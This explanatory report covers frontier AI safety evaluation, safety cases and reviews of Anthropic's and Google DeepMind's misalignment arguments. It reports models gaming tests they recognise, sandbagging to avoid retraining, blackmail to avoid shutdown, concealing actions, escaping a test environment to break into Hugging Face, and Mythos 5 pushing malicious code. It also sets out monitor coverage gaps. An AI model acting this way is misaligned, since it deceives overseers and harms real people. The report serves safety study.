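Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower and measures something different. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes it from the model's system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from automated behaviour audits. In 43% of them, a judge concluded that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its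 confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers need both to decide how far to discount the results.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it is aware of being tested. According to Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that a GPT-5.5 checkpoint mentioned being in an alignment test in 43% of samples, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less often. The blogger akulakov, summarising the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of test sessions the model internally represented the situation as a test without writing that it was one. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports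 that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

### How much awareness changes behaviour

The most informative experiments change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to akulakov, the model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and became slightly more deceptive. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes the same pattern, in which removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

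*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the figure to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment covered one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice warns that it is very tentative. If the effect is general, a test that the model recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

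OpenAI found a bias in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in long safety tests with similar decisions in production, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised its score if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The extra line in the Fable experiment also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the two findings are compatible. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

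There is also evidence that the problem is manageable. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Realistic test environments reduce the problem further. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. Checks against production data then show how accurate the forecasts were, whether or not the model recognised the tests.

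Testing with real traffic works best for ordinary behaviour. Such traffic contains few situations in which a model could do catastrophic harm, so developers still have to invent most of them, and models can more easily recognise invented situations as tests. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic accepts that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Bad behaviour in a test is still worth taking seriously when the model recognises the test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software maintained by real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly,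 that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

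### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test may act better than it otherwise would if the test measures behaviour, or do worse on purpose if it measures ability. This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment by appearing less dangerous, or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values. To sandbag, a model only has to recognise which questions measure a dangerous ability and get some of them wrong.

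Deliberate underperformance is especially damaging to rule-out tests, where a model seems safe only if it fails the tasks. Better prompts and tools can usually reduce ordinary under-elicitation, but a model that underperforms deliberately may continue to do so however well testers prompt it. In that case, more tests of the same kind only add more wrong answers.

Testers can check for sandbagging by looking for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions while solving harder ones of the same type. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score then rises more than such brief training could explain, it probably had the ability already. Neither check is conclusive, because a capable model could imitate a weaker one's mistakes, and the training might teach something new. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging, based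 on an auditing game in which investigators try to find hidden flaws in a model.

*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning. That reasoning may become a less useful source of evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected. IAPS adds that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the systems that evaluated them, which would give a misaligned model a way to corrupt the results without failing any questions.

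## Finding what still needs testing

Developers can only test for dangers that someone has identified, so before a release assessors also have to look for dangers that have been missed. Few companies have promised to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from older high-risk industries. No company scored above 10% for having a process to identify unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more than its policy promises. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the assessment.

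### Checking tests against a list

The simplest method is to make a table with one row for each threat and one column for each test. Assessors mark the threats that each test covers, and any row left empty is a threat that still needs a test.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six public benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, against a list of threats from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code names abilities and tendencies that developers should assess. A language model sorted the questions, and the researchers compared its judgements with human labels on a sample of 597. Of the questions that matched anything on the list, an average of 61.6% concerned stating falsehoods as fact and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The study excluded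 coding and mathematics benchmarks and developers' own tests for dangerous abilities. It therefore shows that popular benchmarks can't replace developers' tests, but it doesn't show whether other tests cover these dangers.

A filled row can also mislead, since even a saturated virology test fills the row for biological weapons. A threat missing from the list has no row, and Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that lists of AI risks can give a false sense of completeness. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three threat models, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out that these are not an exhaustive list.

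### Working backwards from the harm

Assessors can find missing rows by starting from a harm and asking what could cause it. In a fishbone diagram, the harm is the head of the fish and the possible causes are its bones. Suppose a model with filters gives someone instructions for growing a pathogen. The causes might include a jailbreak, stolen weights, a request that the filters misjudged, and a route to the model where the filters were off. Anthropic overlooked the last of these on its contractor platforms.

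Other techniques work forwards. In a hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a system. For a filter, "no" prompts the team to ask when there would be no filtering. That question could also have led someone to the contractor platforms.

Both techniques produce a list of possible causes, which depends on who takes part. Ziosi and colleagues report that fishbone diagrams suit very uncertain situations but work poorly for causes that feed back on each other, such as competition between developers. Someone also has to think of the harm before either technique can be used. Past incidents can help, but many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent events that attracted attention rather than those that were most likely or most severe.

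### Analysing the whole system

Every part of a system can work properly and the system can still cause a loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives this as a reason to apply system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, to AI. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For each command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

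- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is harmful;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

Any of these that leads to a hazard is an unsafe control action. The last step is to work out how each one could happen.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. They reconstructed the company from public documents. Their diagram has three controllers that act directly or indirectly on the company's code: a safety oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. They found eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. With help from a language model, they wrote about 250 scenarios and grouped them into about 30 types.

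In one unsafe control action, the oversight team shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. This can happen even if the monitor raises the alarm and staff recognise the danger, because getting approval for the shutdown takes too long. Testing the model alone would not reveal that delay.

The same team used two related methods. The first checks whether a plan for controlling a system is complete. With it, the team found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in published rules and policies. For example, the documents assign nobody to several important actions, including pausing or restricting a model. They name someone who can expand internal use before an audit is finished, but nobody who can cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have such people without disclosing it.

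The second looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause a failure, and it produced four patterns. In one, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently. In another, agents write so many of the tests and documents that their habits become the standard for judging their later work.

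These counts do not measure how dangerous the company is. Another team could draw the diagram differently and get other numbers, and Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data to confirm or rank their findings. Their search for patterns in ordinary work also assumed that nobody was deliberately evading the controls, so it did not cover a scheming agent. Nor can the analysis find problems outside the diagram. This diagram covers a coding agent inside the company, so even a perfect analysis would have missed unfiltered traffic on a contractor platform.

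### Exploration and outside testers

Open-ended exploration needs less preparation. Testers give a model varied situations and plenty of freedom, and see what it does. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found models resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and have since described four more failures by frontier models acting as agents in high-stakes simulations: covertly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later outcomes, and coaching whistleblowers. Such case studies show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Testers also tend to try what they already find suspicious, so a log of everything they tried is almost as useful as the failures they found, because it shows what hasn't been tested.

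Outside testers can bring expertise that a developer lacks, and they don't share all its assumptions. Most have tested models only through an external interface. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them access to internal systems, staff and documents, much like an employee's. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

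That is a good result for one person's work, but it covered only part of one company's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, in which evaluators get whatever else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. Being able to ask for more matters most for unexpected problems, because nobody can list in advance the files needed to investigate them.

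### Which gaps a delay can close

Postponing a release is enough to fill a gap in testing only when the missing test is known and nobody has run it yet. Anthropic, for example, assessed Opus 4.6 without repeating its bioweapon planning trial, although it already had a method for the trial. With a few more weeks and the money to hire participants, it could have filled that gap and estimated in advance when the result would arrive.

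A known risk with no good test is harder to deal with. Anthropic's tests of automated AI research, for example, are saturated, and delaying a release by three months would not by itself make them informative. Someone has to invent a better test, and nobody can promise when. Models keep improving in the meantime, so a new test may be out of date by the time it is ready.

Delaying a release is least useful against a risk nobody has thought of. People have more time to look, but they may use it to repeat familiar tests, and they can't tell whether they have looked long enough. Anthropic's normal assessments missed the unfiltered contractor traffic for months.

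Once such a risk is discovered, developers can build a test for it. Anthropic built one, but only after Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious code to a real public software repository. Anthropic edited the transcript of the incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, then ran it again. The model still took offensive actions. Anthropic published the transcript so that other researchers could build on the analysis.

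For risks that nobody has imagined, a developer has to rely on measures that don't target a specific threat, such as starting with few users and keeping the ability to withdraw the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says developers should not call a model safe just because they found no problems at deployment. It argues that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the case for their safety.

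### When a test is worth its cost

When a suitable test exists, the developer can estimate whether its result would be worth the money and time. This is called a value-of-information estimate. In the worked example, suppose release brings benefits of $15 million a year before counting any harm. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the safeguards hold against 90% of the criminals, which leaves $7 million in added harm, and a 20% chance that they hold against only 50%, which leaves $35 million.

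Release is worth $8 million a year if the safeguards are strong and loses $20 million if they are weak. With an 80% chance that they are strong, releasing now is worth (0.8 × 8) − (0.2 × 20), or $2.4 million on average.

Suppose a perfect test costs $1 million, and the developer releases the model only if the test shows that the safeguards are strong. This plan is worth (0.8 × 8) − 1, or $5.4 million. The test prevents an average loss of $4 million, so the developer should pay at most that much for it.

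Real tests make mistakes. If the test detects weak safeguards 70% of the time and wrongly fails strong ones 10% of the time, the plan is worth $3.56 million, still more than releasing now. If it detects weak safeguards only half the time and wrongly fails strong ones 20% of the time, the value drops to $2.12 million, and the developer would do better without the test. A test has no value if the developer would release the model whatever the result.

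Delaying release also means losing some of the model's benefits. Suppose a newer model will replace this one in a year, and the perfect test takes three months. Waiting for the result would use up a quarter of that year. Giving access only to vetted users would be worth $5 million a year and add almost no harm.

| Plan | Average value over the year |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone without the test | $2.4 million |
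| Wait for the test, then decide | $3.8 million |
| Release to everyone, run the test, withdraw if the result is bad | $4.4 million |
| Give vetted users access during the test, then decide | $5.05 million |

If the only choice is between waiting and releasing untested, waiting is better as long as the test takes less than about five and a half months. Releasing to everyone and testing afterwards beats waiting in this example, but only because the harm builds up evenly over the year and stops when the developer withdraws the model. With open weights, or if a single attack could kill thousands, an early release could do damage that withdrawal would not undo. Vetted access comes out best because it provides some benefit during the test without exposing the developer to most of the risk.

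The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. A developer that counted its own revenue but not the harm to victims would see no reason to pay for the test. The calculation can't include a danger nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign it a probability.

### Turning gaps into conditions

A developer that releases a model with some evidence missing can tie the release to that evidence. In the worked example, it might set four conditions:

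- Only vetted users have access until the test is finished.
- Staff act on serious alerts within a day, and the company tracks what share of the traffic its monitors cover.
- The result is due in three months. If it is late, access stays restricted.
- After general release, the developer restricts or withdraws the model if new attacks suggest that the safeguards hold against fewer than 85% of criminals.

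The 85% figure comes from the same arithmetic. The added harm would equal the $15 million benefit if the safeguards held against about 79%, so 85% leaves some room for error. The third condition is the easiest to forget, but if a missed deadline changes nothing, the developer has little reason to finish the test.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Fable 5 for one subject. It sent requests that could serve both peaceful and harmful biology, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, to another model, Opus 5. The company said it would open this work to trusted users later. Restricting one subject sacrifices far fewer benefits than holding back the whole model, but this restriction shut out professional biologists, who had the most to gain.

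For monitoring, Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the rules that confine agents, and the volume of agent-written code per human reviewer. A withdrawal trigger also needs a named person with the authority to act on it, and some of the published policies they examined did not name one.

### Whether the promised work was done

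Companies often promise more work when they release a model or publish a policy, and their record of following through is mixed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it said it would soon publish an assessment of the model's potential for sabotage. It did so on 11 February 2026, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. A draft of xAI's policy had included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests, but the final version from August 2025 left them out.

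Anthropic also keeps a dated public record of its broader safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These goals apply to the whole company rather than to a particular release, but the record shows what happens to promised work. Anthropic planned to outdo its bug bounties and judged, by a standard it had set itself, that it had done so ahead of schedule. Its automated attacker was tested on eight questions against each of three versions of its biological classifiers, and it matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The attacker took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

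Anthropic delayed or scaled back other goals. It moved the deadline for prototypes of extreme security measures from May to September 2026, then reported in October that it had broadly achieved the goal, though it had set aside physical security controls to do other work. It tested its arguments about alignment on models with planted flaws, but less extensively than it had intended.

It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the document that sets out how Claude should behave, because these checks had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later check again found nothing. This is a sensible reason to drop a duplicate check, but one of Carlucci and colleagues' patterns begins in much the same way. In that pattern, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything and let exceptions build up, each time for a good reason, until several safeguards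 have weakened together.

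## Putting the evidence into one argument

A safety case is a written explanation of why the evidence, taken together, means that a model is safe enough to release. It sets out each step so that a reader can check it. Somebody has to give this explanation because test results, harm estimates and red-team findings don't settle a release decision by themselves.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which specifies what is safe, in what setting and for how long. The top claim rests on sub-claims that would together make it true, and evidence supports the lowest-level sub-claims. The case also needs reasoning that links the levels, such as an explanation of why a given test measures the ability in question or why the sub-claims are enough. Anything that could break one of these links is called a defeater.

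In the worked example, the top claim might be that the model, offered to the public with its safeguards for the next year, will add less than $10 million in harm. Four sub-claims could support it:

- Without safeguards, the model would add at most $70 million.
- The safeguards hold against at least 90% of the criminals who meet them.
- Every route to the model passes through the safeguards.
- The developer will notice and respond if any of this changes.

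The first two sub-claims give the figure of $7 million. Red-team results support the second but are irrelevant to the third. If one criminal in ten has a route around the safeguards, the harm rises to $13.3 million, as calculated earlier, and the top claim is false. When a developer has to write down the third sub-claim, someone has to find evidence for it.

### Three lines of argument

The simplest argument is that the model could not cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it. The evidence comes mostly from rule-out tests, and the developer doesn't need to show anything about its safeguards or what the model is inclined to do. Once a model does too well on those tests, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm. If the risk is misalignment, the developer can also argue that the model would not attempt the harm, but this doesn't work for criminal misuse because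 the criminal supplies the intention.

Each argument is harder to support than the one before. A test can show a lack of ability fairly directly, at least if the testers tried hard enough. Testing safeguards requires a capable attacker, and when the risk is misalignment, that attacker is the model itself. Nobody can observe a model's inclinations directly, so developers infer them from its behaviour, internal activity and training.

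Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the model's inability to cause harm. By November of that year, Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) described models that could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if unmonitored. Bowman was discussing Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. He considered the traditional division of safety arguments into capability, control and alignment inadequate for current models. Inability has also become harder to argue for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from models in July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

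A developer who argues that a model would not attempt harm still needs an argument from inability. The developer is relying on tests of the model's behaviour, which are weak evidence if the model can fool them, so the developer has to show that it can't.

### Anthropic's misalignment argument, claim by claim

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is built this way. It covers the models that existed on 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. It addresses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

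Anthropic describes eight pathways. A model could quietly hold back effort on safety research, or undermine particular projects. It could plant backdoors in code or poison training data to help later misaligned models. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's. Finally, it could interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

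**Claim 1** is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Most of the later claims depend on it, because they rely on the absence of any sign of a problem as evidence that there is no problem. Tests give only a lower bound on this ability. The first of the four limitations Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

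**Claim 2** is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. This claim draws on more direct observation than any of the others. In an April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. Anthropic's judgement, which goes beyond what it observed, is that its models overreach when trying to do a good job and have no further aim.

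Anthropic added the caveats that it is hard to detect when a model is holding back effort, and that the company had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's test in which Mythos 5 attacked real software. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, reported that in nine of 43 runs the model had taken actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

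The amount of known misalignment also depends on how well anyone has searched for it. Anthropic's first search for cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during cybersecurity tests missed a set of transcripts. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

**Claim 3** is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. "Pervasive" means that it would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. Four lines of reasoning lead to this claim:

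- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no sign of it. Anthropic concludes that it is unlikely in the new ones.
- Researchers have deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, and the results were not subtle. This makes an accidental and unnoticed case "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic says it is less sure of this since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.
- The training that produced these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
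- The alignment assessment, which had many chances to find it, did not. Anthropic again concludes that it is unlikely.

Experiments and tests support all four, but in each case someone had to judge how far the results apply to the new models.

**Claim 4** concerns misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The argument is similar to the one for Claim 3 but weaker, since a test can easily miss a rare trigger. Anthropic therefore claims only that the expected harm is low. It also argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe, and it thinks current models can't do that.

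**Claim 5** is that mitigation would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. For most harms from internal use, Anthropic's argument has four steps. A misbehaving model would probably try more than once, monitors would probably cover some of the attempts, they would probably catch at least one, and staff would then probably stop the harm. A developer can test the third step by planting bad behaviour and counting how much the monitors catch. The first step is a prediction about a model that nobody has seen. For customer use, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe, and relies more on the claim that catastrophe is less likely there than inside the company.

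**Claim 6** is that mitigation is somewhat likely to work even against unknown pervasive misalignment. Anthropic gives this claim less than a page, compared with about twelve for Claim 3, and relies mainly on the misalignment being absent.

**Claims 7 and 8** cover risks that the other claims leave out. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so little risk lies outside the eight pathways. Claim 8 is that deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor planted by an employee, poses little risk because it would be hard to do undetected and few people would have a reason to try. Both claims are almost entirely judgements. No test measures how much of the risk lies on pathways nobody has described, and it had recently emerged that Anthropic's first Risk Report missed one route, through the company's own contractor platforms.

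### What "unlikely" adds up to

Anthropic combines these claims much as a risk model combines numbers. It splits the risk from the eight pathways according to three types of misalignment. For each type, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment is present, times the expected harm if it is, times the chance that mitigation fails.

| Misalignment | Present? | Harm if present | Mitigation fails? |
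|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Low (Claim 2) | Unlikely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat unlikely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included at left | Unlikely (Claim 5) |

The total risk is the sum of the three rows, plus any risk that remains after Claims 7 and 8. For known misalignment, the first factor gives no protection, so protection depends entirely on the other two. For pervasive misalignment, the argument sets no limit on the harm, so nearly all the reassurance has to come from Claim 3.

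Probabilities are harder to combine when they are stated in words than in numbers. Suppose "probably" means 80% for each of the four steps in Claim 5. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, which is less than even. For the whole chain to reach about 80%, each step has to be about 95% certain.

The four lines of evidence behind Claim 3 have the opposite effect, because each is a separate reason to believe the same thing. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% chance of pervasive misalignment, and that a line rated "unlikely" would by itself lower this to 20%, and one rated "somewhat unlikely" to 40%. If the lines are independent, together they lower it to just below 3%, which is fairly described as "very unlikely".

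But the lines of evidence are not fully independent. Those based on earlier models and on the alignment assessment both assume Claim 1, that a misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Claim 1 is wrong, in which case those two lines provide no evidence. The overall chance of pervasive misalignment is then about 8%, and about three-quarters of that comes from cases where Claim 1 is wrong. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why better evidence on whether models can hide misalignment would strengthen a developer's argument more than another round of behaviour tests.

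### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 argument

METR reviewed the August misalignment section, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based on the report alone. METR had much more material when it examined an earlier version of the argument, in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6. It received an unredacted copy, asked for more information on over two dozen points, and drew on its own tests of the model.

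The earlier argument used the same eight pathways and four general claims. Anthropic argued that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, that its alignment assessment had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It also argued that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

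METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the four general claims and three of the eight pathways. It at least mostly agreed with every claim except the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals, about which it was uncertain. Claim 1 of the August report is a close successor to that claim.

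One of METR's two main objections was that the alignment evidence was weak. Many of the test scenarios were artificial, models can probably recognise them as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often that happened or how it changed behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the conditions were not identical. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. These cases show that an assessment can miss misbehaviour, though they don't show a coherent plan to do harm. METR suspected that the assessment had also missed other behaviour of similar severity.

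The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, which METR also criticised in its review of the automated-research section. METR wanted Anthropic to state which abilities sabotage would require, in a form that a test could prove wrong. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off.

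An exchange between Anthropic and METR about one experiment shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6, when told to complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, was much better at it than earlier models. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

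METR also noticed that the new report didn't state its assumption that no other AI developer uses Claude at scale with poorer safeguards. If one does, the argument about sabotage at other developers is much weaker. Anthropic's report from the previous summer had stated this assumption, and METR thought the new one should too.

METR's most concrete recommendation was to extend the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10%, a model that misbehaved in 20 randomly chosen sessions would have an 88% chance of being monitored in at least one of them. If it misbehaved only once, the chance would be 10%. Monitoring at 10% would therefore probably catch a careless model, but it would probably miss one that waits for a single good opportunity.

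METR accepted the conclusion despite doubting much of the support, partly because the pathways are demanding and it found the reasoning sufficient for five of them. It also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. That is useful evidence about what the model can do, since many people were trying to get the most out of it. But it is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, and here too it came only after the release. The fourth cybersecurity incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, involved an early version of the same model in January 2026. It happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use is still accurate, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the incident in March.

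After Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was the request to spell out which abilities sabotage would require. The other was that the argument had treated reinforcement learning as almost the only source of misalignment, although earlier stages of training could also cause it. The objections about evaluation awareness and the survey remained.

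### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Unlike METR, which worked with the developer, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) relied almost entirely on published documents for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

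In that argument, the developer claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Tests on proxy tasks are then meant to show that the model lacks at least one of them. Showing either inability would be enough, but having two sets of tests gives less protection than it seems to if a model could deliberately fail both.

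Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases with the aim of leaving no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, helped develop the method. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. They then checked the scope and logic, drew up their own list of routes to harm, weighed the evidence, and built three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

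The reviewers had trouble with the case's scope from the start. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision or had written it as research. Google DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covers "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a research team or to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory.

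The reviewers then gave counterexamples to the first half of the argument. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both incidents began with one change that passed through ordinary controls, and neither required stealth.

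These examples weaken the claim that normal oversight prevents severe harm, although Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, so a developer could reply that its argument covered only deliberate sabotage. That would be a limited defence, since a saboteur could presumably make the same kind of change on purpose. Barrett and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind supported its claim about human employees with a short analogy and no case studies or formal threat modelling.

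The reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the broader claim that it lacks that ability in real use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. They also considered giving the evidence numerical weights but decided not to publish any because the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

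The reviewers make three counter-cases. The first is that the tests can't show that the model lacks dangerous abilities, because there is no proof that it wasn't underperforming on purpose. The second is that human oversight is weaker than the argument assumes, because AI systems work faster than people can check them and copies of a model tend to fail in the same way. The third is that testing a product is no substitute for examining the organisation that makes it. This reflects practice in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where regulators also look at how a company develops and maintains what it sells.

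Barrett and colleagues found so many gaps that they say they might have sent the case back early and asked for the missing analysis if they had been in close contact with the developer. This is a harsh standard for what may have been a research paper. They acknowledge that they applied the standard for a deployment decision, and they attribute the shortcomings more to the state of the field than to Google DeepMind. They also praise the company for publishing an argument clear enough to critique. Some of the shortcomings they list, such as departures from the preferred notation for safety cases, matter much less than the undefined scope.

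### Whether safety cases help

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them want a particular answer. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long warned that anyone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. A developer under commercial pressure has an even stronger reason to stop looking once the argument seems complete. Barrett and colleagues followed Leveson's advice by trying to show that the model was unsafe.

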